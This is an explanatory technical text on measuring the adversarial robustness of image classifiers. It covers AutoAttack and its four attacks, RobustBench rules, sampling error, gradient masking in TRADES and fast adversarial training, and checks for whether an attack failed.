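Suppose a picture has logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The formula for turning logits into probabilities gives about 87%, 12% and 2%. With $p_i$ for the probability of class i and $z_i$ for its logit, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives 500, 300 and 100. The order of the classes stays the same for every picture, so neither clean accuracy nor true robust accuracy changes. But the probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, and single-precision arithmetic, which most networks use, rounds a number that small to zero. The correct class then has a probability of exactly 1, and every term in the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never moves the picture from its starting point.

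The DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference between logits by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. After rescaling, it is −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is also −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model classifies the picture correctly and becomes positive when a wrong class has the largest logit.

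This failure occurred with a 2019 CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, which has 81.30% clean accuracy. An improved form of PGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% of test pictures correctly classified, which would be the highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard today. The full AutoAttack set left 40.22%. Croce and Hein confirmed the cause by dividing the network's logits by a constant, after which PGD with cross-entropy worked much better. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they had not been misled by this failure.

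### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack uses these four attacks with the same settings for every model:

| Attack | Uses gradients | Effort per picture |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Yes | One run of 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Yes | Nine target classes, 100 steps each |
| FAB, targeted | Yes | Nine target classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | No | Up to 5,000 queries |

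APGD, or Auto-PGD, is PGD with automatic control of the step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, which can carry a pixel value across its whole allowed range, and blends each step with the previous one to smooth the path. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
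- The step size did not change at the last check, and the highest loss so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the picture with the highest loss so far. For example, with a budget of 8/255, the first steps have size 16/255. If only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) raised the loss, APGD continues from the best picture with steps of 8/255. The long first stage explores widely, and the later stages search more closely around the best picture.

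Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with the DLR loss. Its average advantage over the best single version was only 0.8 points with cross-entropy and 1.9 with DLR. Changing APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average score by 5.5 points, so the loss mattered more than the step size.

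The targeted attack changes the DLR formula slightly. With t for the target class, it becomes

$$-\,\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

If the denominator were still $z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}$ and the target were the third-ranked class, the numerator and denominator would be equal. The loss would then stay at −1, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that flips the label, whereas APGD searches for the highest loss within the budget. At each step, FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if the change it finds is no larger than ε. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, not of cross-entropy, so large logits do not stop it in the same way.

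Square Attack uses only the model's output scores. It makes random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to an error. It is usually weaker than the gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 but still works when gradients are useless.

### Why all four attacks must fail

One successful change is enough to rule a picture out, so AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four attacks fail on it:

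$$\text{AutoAttack accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min_{k=1,\dots,4}\mathbf 1\big[\text{attack }k\text{ fails on picture }i\big]$$

A picture that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as a success for every attack.

The next table gives Croce and Hein's results for six CIFAR-10 networks. The budget is 8/255 for most of them and 0.031, which is almost the same, for those by Atzmon and Xiao.

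| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
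| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Each attack falls well short of the best attack on at least one of the 49 models in the study. The largest gap is 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, about 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for APGD with DLR. FAB did not fool Xiao and colleagues' network on any of the pictures it had classified correctly, while Square Attack fooled it on most of them.

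The attacks also succeed on different pictures. On Wang and Zhang's network, FAB alone leaves 29.10% accuracy and the full set leaves 26.93%, so the other attacks succeed on 217 test pictures, out of 10,000, where FAB fails. Averaging the four attacks' scores would give 48.8%, a looser upper bound on robust accuracy than FAB's score alone. Croce and colleagues criticise DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, for averaging in this way.

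AutoAttack runs its attacks in turn and skips pictures on which an earlier attack fooled the model, so less robust models take less time to test. On one graphics card, the full test took 15.1 hours for a CIFAR-10 network with 78.8% robust accuracy and 1.6 hours for a small ImageNet network with 25.3%.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models (those that always give the same output for the same input) from recent papers on robust classifiers. For all but one model, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The median difference was 3.9 points, so even a typical published score was too high.

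In the one exception, AutoAttack's score was 52.84% and the published score was 52.81%. The original team had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or up to 36,000 steps per picture. AutoAttack uses at most 1,900 gradient-based steps per picture, plus the Square Attack queries.

Some of the differences may have other causes. A few of the original papers tested only a subset of the pictures, and Croce and Hein retrained some networks because the originals were unavailable. But differences of 30 points are much too large to explain this way.

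Correcting the scores also changes the ranking. The original papers reported 66.9% robust accuracy for Wang and Zhang's network and 62.5% for Carmon and colleagues'. Under AutoAttack, the figures are 26.93% and 59.53%. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, Wang and Zhang's falls from second place to 22nd. Mądry and colleagues' network rises from 17th to tenth, so several later methods had seemed to improve on it only because their tests were weaker.

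Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences, which add randomness to the model's computation. Against these defences, APGD averages 20 gradients at each step, because a single gradient may reflect only one random draw. The attacks lowered all nine published scores, seven of them by more than 10 points.

### RobustBench's rules and standings

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models from different teams. Its maintainers run the test themselves and accept only models that satisfy three conditions:

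- The output generally has non-zero gradients with respect to the input. A model that first rounds its input to a few levels fails this condition.
- The same input always gives the same output.
- The model does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies a picture.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. Each entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, though the network can stay private. The leaderboard temporarily accepts results without the network but marks them as unverified, and it marks models that used extra training data.

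A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest score from AutoAttack or any other valid attack. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021, an additional attack lowered the AutoAttack scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. For Xiao and colleagues' network, Square Attack with 30 random starts lowered the score much more, from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning in such cases that its result may be unreliable.

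The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks at this budget was 59.53% in the 2020 re-evaluation. The leading model in 2021 had a best known robust accuracy of 66.56%, and MeanSparse, the leader in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, has 75.28%. The 2020 and 2026 scores both come from AutoAttack, so weaker testing does not explain the improvement between them.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the pictures a model might meet, so the score would differ somewhat on another sample. If the accuracy under attack is p on n independent pictures, its standard error is

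$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the value for an unlimited supply of similar pictures. For an accuracy of 60%:

| Test pictures | Standard error | 95% margin | A lead of 0.4 points, in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | ±9.6 points | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | ±3.0 points | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 points | 40 |

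Researchers often test on small samples because attacks are slow. For instance, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images. RobustBench uses all 10,000 test images for each CIFAR dataset and a fixed set of 5,000 for ImageNet.

Suppose two models score 60.4% and 60.0% on separate samples of 10,000 pictures. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one score, or about 0.7 points, so a lead of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance. But models are normally tested on the same pictures, and a picture that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the pictures that one model classifies correctly and the other doesn't.

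Let b be the number of pictures that only the first model classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only the second does. The lead is b − c pictures, and if the models are equally robust, its standard error is about √(b + c) pictures. Two cases give the same lead of 40 pictures:

| Disagreements | Split | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 170 to 130 | 17 pictures | 2.3 |
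| 1,000 | 520 to 480 | 32 pictures | 1.3 |

The lead is statistically significant at the 5% level in the first case but not in the second. It stops being significant above about 400 disagreements. A model and a slightly modified copy may well stay below that number, but two networks with different designs probably won't. With 1,000 test pictures, a lead of 0.4 points is only four pictures. Even if those were the only disagreements, two equally good models would split them four to nil one time in eight.

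Pairing matters less for larger leads. MeanSparse's lead of 1.57 points over the network it modifies is about 2.5 standard errors even without pairing. To allow paired comparisons, a paper has to publish the result for each picture, not just the total.

There are three other sources of error. One is randomness in the attack, which is negligible for AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on four models and found standard deviations below 0.02 points. Differences between training runs can matter more. A significant lead shows that one trained network beats another, but comparing the training methods requires several networks trained with each. Finally, the error from a weak attack doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The 79.67% score for Atzmon and colleagues' network comes from 10,000 pictures and has a sampling margin of only ±0.8 points, but it is at least 39 points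 too high.

### Ranking the attacks

Researchers who propose a new attack usually choose the models and computing-time limits used to compare it with older ones. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions. It used nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and allowed each attack up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture.

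Their measure, called optimality, covers all budgets at once. For each picture, they record the smallest successful change found by an attack, which gives a curve of accuracy against budget. They also combine all the attacks into one curve by taking the smallest change that any of them found. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. Then

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}\times\varepsilon_0-\text{area under the attack's curve}}{\text{clean accuracy}\times\varepsilon_0-\text{area under the combined curve}}$$

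For example, suppose clean accuracy is 0.8 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.1, so their product is 0.080. If the area is 0.031 under the attack's curve and 0.030 under the combined curve, optimality is $(0.080 - 0.031)/(0.080 - 0.030) = 0.049/0.050$, or 98%. A score of 100% would mean that no other attack in the test found a smaller change for any picture.

Under ℓ∞, the targeted version of APGD came first on both datasets, with an average optimality of 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. The untargeted version scored 97.5% and 97.0%, and the single-step FGSM scored only 62.9% on CIFAR-10. Under ℓ2, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) came first on both datasets, though APGD also scored 92.9% on CIFAR-10. These results support AutoAttack's reliance on APGD, but AttackBench did not rank the full AutoAttack set. No attack reached 100%, which is a reason to combine several.

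The same attack can also score very differently depending on the software library. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, APGD scored 97.5% in its original code but 77.5% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). ART's version defaulted to five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes too early. On ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% and the AdvLib version 97.0%. The loss again made a large difference, because the original defaulted to cross-entropy and AdvLib to DLR.

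*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same tests and again names APGD among the few consistently strong attacks. It highlights that APGD's optimality fell from 90.9% in one library to 26% in another under the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of all the changes. Under ℓ∞, the fall was 20 points. The paper's advice to check an attack's code before relying on it applies to both norms.

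### Attack sets that claim to beat AutoAttack

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four parts by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automated the choice in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that fool the network on the most additional pictures per extra step. They built one set for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each using a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and then tested 45 of the top defences on RobustBench. The sets matched or beat earlier ones on all but one defence, and for 29 they found a lower robust accuracy than any previously known. AutoAttack therefore often missed some adversarial examples, though these counts don't show how many.

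On the network used to build AutoAE, it is mathematically guaranteed to fool at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many pictures as the best possible combination of the available attacks with the same number of steps. The guarantee doesn't extend to other networks, so the results on the 45 defences are better evidence.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds sets of attacks that look for the smallest change that fools a model. The paper used 17 models to choose the attacks and 13 others to test them, with 1,000 pictures per model. Its largest set can use up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per picture. Under ℓ∞, this set was slightly weaker than AutoAttack, with scores on the 13 test models averaging 0.2 points higher, though it matched or beat AutoAttack on five of them.

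Under ℓ2, the new set was stronger by 1.5 points on average and at least as strong on all 13. But none of those 13 models had trained against ℓ2 attacks. The largest gain, from 20.3% to 15.5%, was on an ImageNet model trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Four of the models used to build the set had trained specifically against ℓ2 attacks, and on these the new set found almost nothing more:

| Model trained against ℓ2 attacks | AutoAttack | New set |
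|---|---|---|
| Augustin and colleagues | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 70.3% | 70.4% |
| Rade and colleagues | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 73.3% | 73.3% |

The comparison should favour the new set, since these models were used to help choose its attacks. AutoAttack therefore seems close to the best that known attacks of this kind can do against adversarially trained models tested under the norm they were trained for. The true robust accuracy could still be lower, because all these attacks might miss the same adversarial examples. The new sets are more useful for testing a model under a norm it was not trained for.

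### The case for a common standard, and its limits

When teams all run the same standard attacks, a reader can compare their models without first working out which team ran the weaker test. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it has largely become one. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool for RobustBench. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, another gradient-based attack and AutoAttack, along with the worst case for each picture. Separate results can show which attacks a model withstands, but the lowest valid combined score is the one to compare between models.

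Researchers can also optimise against a fixed test. A defence can score well by exploiting a weakness in the four attacks, which is one reason RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks, designed for a particular model. Croce and colleagues also acknowledge that the leaderboard's entry rules may discourage research on the defences it excludes, such as randomised models.

AutoAttack is less useful for comparing models without adversarial training. Hesse and colleagues found that it reduced nearly all of them to accuracy below 0.1, so they used a weaker test that could tell them apart. Such a test can rank these models by how easily they fail, but its scores are not good estimates of robust accuracy.

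Testing only at the standard budget misses other differences between models. Scionis and colleagues varied the budget and found that all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking under ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, two networks led at 8/255 with 67.8% robust accuracy each, while one by Gowal and colleagues had 66.5%. Over the full range of budgets, Gowal and colleagues' network scored highest, with 87.7 out of 100 against 83.8 for the next best. The same network kept only 9.1% accuracy at the ℓ1 budget that AutoAttack normally uses. Someone choosing between models should therefore compare them at several budgets and under every norm that matters for the intended use.

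## Checking whether the attack failed rather than the model held

When a model still classifies a picture correctly after an attack, either no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or the attack missed one. Attacks often miss many at once because of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients point attacks in useless directions although adversarial examples remain nearby. Masking can make a model seem to avoid the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because a network usually has to stop using some fragile but predictive features to become robust, while one that only has misleading gradients can keep using them and so maintain high clean accuracy while scoring well under a weak attack.

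### How gradients become misleading

As the previous section showed, very large logits can turn the cross-entropy gradient into zeros. This can happen even if nobody rescales the logits on purpose. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, notes that a change to a network's last layer can widen the gap between the top logit and the rest without changing any prediction. The gradient shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. With two classes, the wrong class has a probability of 0.7% at a gap of 5 and two in a billion at a gap of 20. When the gradient is very small, attacks with few steps can stall even where longer attacks would succeed.

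Some models add random noise to the picture or to their internal values, so every pass gives a different gradient. Suppose the average gradient for one pixel value is +1, and a single pass adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. The gradient then has the right sign only 58% of the time, and the attack moves this value almost at random. Averaging 20 passes raises this to 81%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%. Attackers commonly average gradients this way, but Croce and colleagues warn that it may not be enough, and that noise also weakens black-box attacks.

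On a jagged loss surface, the gradient is correct but only describes how the loss changes very close to the current point. Suppose that moving one pixel value by t steps of 1/255 changes the loss by 0.1t + 0.3 sin(5t). Going from the bottom of the allowed range (t = −8) to the top (t = 8) raises the loss by about 2. But the sine term leaves the slope positive at only 53% of the points in between, so the gradient's sign is little better than a random guess at which direction raises the loss across the range. Square Attack compares losses at points far apart, so small ripples affect it much less.

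### Two TRADES runs with different random seeds

In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues found masking in a method that many researchers use as a baseline. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 several times with β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. From each run they kept the version with the highest accuracy under ten steps of PGD on validation pictures. Two of these runs differed only in the random seed:

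| Test | Normal run | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| APGD, DLR | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack, all four | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Someone who ran only PGD would choose the faulty network, which looks better on both measures. AutoAttack shows that its robust accuracy is at most about half that of the normal network. The faulty network's PGD and AutoAttack scores are 18.3 points apart. PGD was run on validation images and AutoAttack on test images, but this can't explain the gap, because the same was true for the normal network and its scores are only 4.1 points apart.

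Li and colleagues repeated the training ten times at each of several settings to find out how often this happens. They counted a run as faulty if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of faulty runs out of ten.

| β | Batch 128, rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
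|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Low β, small batches and high learning rates make the failure more likely, and it is also more common with more classes. At β = 3 and a batch size of 256, none of the six CIFAR-10 runs failed, but all three runs failed on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

These runs kept the learning rate constant. When the team cut it twice during training, as is more usual, all three runs at β = 1 still failed, and masking made the trade-off look better under PGD than it was. Lowering β from 6 to 1 raised average clean accuracy from 55.7% to 62.7% and barely changed accuracy under PGD, which went from 29.4% to 28.8%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 24.4% to 4.8%. The TRADES curve for CIFAR-10 given earlier comes from PGD alone, so its low-β end may be somewhat too favourable. In Li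 and colleagues' tests, one of six CIFAR-10 runs at β = 1 failed.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the attack that TRADES uses in training. Training reduces the largest difference this attack finds between the network's outputs on clean and altered pictures. That difference can shrink because the network becomes stable, or because it develops a jagged surface on which the attack no longer finds the large differences. In one faulty run, accuracy on attacked training pictures suddenly caught up with accuracy on clean ones and at times exceeded it, which means the perturbations were making the pictures easier to classify. The weight gradient of the TRADES divergence term spiked when the problem began, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady.

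The team then replaced the training attack with ordinary PGD, which raises the loss on the correct label. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack returned to a normal 4.2 points, but clean accuracy was 50.3%, about three points lower than in normal TRADES runs. The result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the swap also changes the perturbations in other ways.

Some faulty runs recovered on their own after an unusually large weight update, and Li and colleagues' remedy imitates this. After each epoch, they compute a stationarity score (defined below) that measures whether PGD has finished its search. If the score exceeds a threshold, they add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also never keep a version of the network whose score is above the threshold. On seeds that had failed, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%,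 about the same as in normal runs, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on single-step attacks can cause masking much more abruptly. *Fast is better than free* introduced the term "catastrophic overfitting" for the sudden collapse under PGD mentioned earlier. Unlike robust overfitting, this collapse also appears on the training images, because the network has overfitted to one attack rather than to one set of images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same collapse with a single step of another attack, so the problem is not specific to FGSM.

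Pan trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks also fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Since the FGSM attack no longer fooled the network, the network was in effect training on clean images. Three steps of PGD were too few to reveal the collapse and left accuracy as high as 86%.

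The training loss barely changes when robustness collapses. Pan moved the weights gradually from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed values. Accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters along the way, but the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%, so minimizing it did almost nothing to move the weights back. Pan's remedy resets the weights to the running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best. With a modified single-step loss, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this rule and none of four with it. The rule fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually collapses too.

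Clean accuracy does not show whether a network's robustness has collapsed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) lists FGSM-trained ImageNet networks with 48.50% clean accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 48.55% at 6/255. Under fifty steps of PGD, accuracy was 25.86% at 4/255 and 0.08% at 6/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an FGSM-trained network had 84.9% clean accuracy and 0.0% under AutoAttack. The same type of network trained with N-FGSM, which adds strong noise before the single step, had 41.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, though its clean accuracy was about ten points lower, at 74.7%.

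Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared 21 training methods on the same 18-layer network, with three runs each. This table shows four of them on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | 50-step PGD minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 3.7 points |
| LIET, single-step | 80.7% | 56.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 6.0 points |
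| SSAT, single-step | 84.8% | 52.4% | 51.5% | 38.3% | 13.1 points |
| ELLE, single-step | 77.8% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 32.5% | 14.7 points |

A gap of about four to six points between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is normal here, because AutoAttack is a better attack. SSAT's gap is much larger. With PGD results alone, SSAT would seem to make a reasonable trade, losing a little robustness for higher clean accuracy.

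ELLE's AutoAttack accuracy has a standard deviation of 25.3 points over three runs, which implies that one run scored only about 3%, unless another did better than any method in the benchmark. Its PGD scores vary so little that every run must have kept at least 45% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Pan and Yao also chose each network by its validation accuracy under ten-step PGD, which hides any collapse after the chosen checkpoint but can't screen out a network that scores well under PGD because of gradient masking.

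Researchers have not settled on a cause of catastrophic overfitting. Pan attributes it to the weights drifting in directions that hardly affect the training loss. Mehouachi and Jabari found that the gradient concentrates in a few pixel values as the collapse begins. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern and neglects the rest of the picture. These accounts may describe different aspects of the same event.

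### More steps, more restarts and larger budgets

The easiest check is to run the same attack for longer and from more starting points. Accuracy should fall and then level off. If it is still falling, the attack stopped too early and the score is too high. Levelling off is weaker evidence that the score is right, because extra steps and restarts don't help much when they all follow misleading gradients. SSAT's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when PGD was increased from ten steps to fifty, but AutoAttack lowered it by another 13 points.

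Accuracy under attack should also never exceed clean accuracy. If it does, the attack is correcting some of the model's mistakes, and the evaluator should count those pictures as errors.

The next check is to raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. The earlier example of uniformly grey pictures showed that a budget of half the pixel range limits accuracy on ten equally common classes to 10%. With the full range, the attacker can replace any picture with any other, so accuracy must be zero unless the model gives every picture the same label. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) cites an attack's failure with unlimited changes as a recognised sign of a flawed test. Accuracy that rises with the budget is another sign, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

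Zero accuracy at a large perturbation size rules out only a gross failure of the attack. An attack can succeed on every image at 128/255 and still miss most of the adversarial examples within 8/255.

### Black-box attacks and AutoAttack's warning

An attacker who has the gradients also has the outputs, so white-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones. If a black-box attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading.

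The CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues is the standard example. AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy from the published 52.4% to 18.50%. More than ten points of that drop came from Square Attack, which ran after the gradient-based attacks. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. The single run must therefore have missed many adversarial examples, and even 7.40% may be too high.

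This case led Croce and colleagues to add a warning to AutoAttack, which appears when Square Attack lowers the score more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result, or 20 pictures in a test set of 10,000. The warning means the score may be too high and the model needs an attack designed for it, but it doesn't show how large the error is. On Wang and Zhang's network from the previous section, accuracy was 66.8% under Square Attack and 69.6% under APGD with cross-entropy. The 2.8-point gap is a sign of masking, but the full set of attacks lowered accuracy much further, to 26.9%.

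The absence of a warning is weak evidence that the attacks worked, because Square Attack can miss the same adversarial examples as the gradient-based attacks. It is a random search with a limited number of queries, and noise inside a model can hinder both kinds of attack.

### Loss surfaces and the stationarity score

A plot of the loss around a picture can show why an attack fails. Li and colleagues altered a picture in two directions at once, one given by the signs of the gradient and the other by random signs, and plotted the loss at each combination. The plotted surface is usually smooth around a robust network, but it was highly jagged for their faulty TRADES network.

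Such a plot covers only two of the 3,072 directions around a single picture. A surface flattened by saturated outputs also looks smooth. Even among networks without masking, smoothness is a poor measure of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients.

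The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) gives a number for each attacked picture. Let x be the clean picture, $x^k$ the picture after k steps of PGD, and g the gradient of the loss at $x^k$. Then

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\,g\big\rangle=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\big\langle x^k-x,\,g\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $g$. The score is how much the loss could still rise within the budget if the loss were linear around $x^k$.

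For example, suppose a picture has three values, the budget is 8 steps of 1/255, and the gradient is 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 per step. PGD has moved the values by +8, −8 and −4 steps. The first two changes are already the best the budget allows, but moving the third from −4 to +8 would add 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 to the loss. The formula gives the same answer, 8 × 0.6 − 3.6 = 1.2.

A score near zero means that the gradient gives PGD no direction that would increase the loss further within the budget. A high score means that PGD stopped too early or that the gradient keeps changing direction. In Li and colleagues' faulty run, the score jumped while accuracy under PGD hardly changed, so the score revealed a problem that the usual validation test missed. Because the score depends on the scale of the logits, it is more useful for comparing epochs of one run than for comparing different models. It is also zero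 wherever the gradient is zero, so it cannot detect masking from fully saturated outputs. A low score also does not rule out a higher loss elsewhere within the budget.

### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks look for symptoms. Zimmermann and colleagues instead test the attack on a problem with a known answer, much as programmers use a unit test to check one piece of code. For each test picture, their method works as follows:

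1. Draw random altered pictures, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Pass them all through the network without its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the clean picture and the pictures inside the budget, and one for the pictures at the limit. Skip the test picture if this layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original ones.
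5. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the clean picture.

Every picture at the limit is an adversarial example for the new classifier, so a sound attack should find one. To pass, an attack must succeed on at least 95% of the test pictures and do much better than random guessing with about as many tries. If random guessing does nearly as well, the test is too easy. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack fails if it doesn't meet both conditions on any version.

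Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze these statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

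The other defence uses a detector to reject inputs that look suspicious, and the original attack ignored the detector. An attack that also avoided detection reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. Defences of this type need two tests, one in which the planted example must escape detection and one in which it must trigger the detector. An attack that ignores the detector can pass one of these tests but should not pass both.

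Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's errors. The planted test can't reveal this mistake because its two-class model always labels the clean picture correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the team could not make the test harder. The test also assumes an ordinary last layer, so models that classify in other ways need their own version of it.

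### Passing every check

An attack that passes the planted test can find some adversarial examples in a similar network. Even combined with the other checks, a pass doesn't show that the attack has found all of those in the original. In one of Pan's runs, validation accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high while robustness on the test set collapsed, and no validation measure Pan knew of revealed the collapse.

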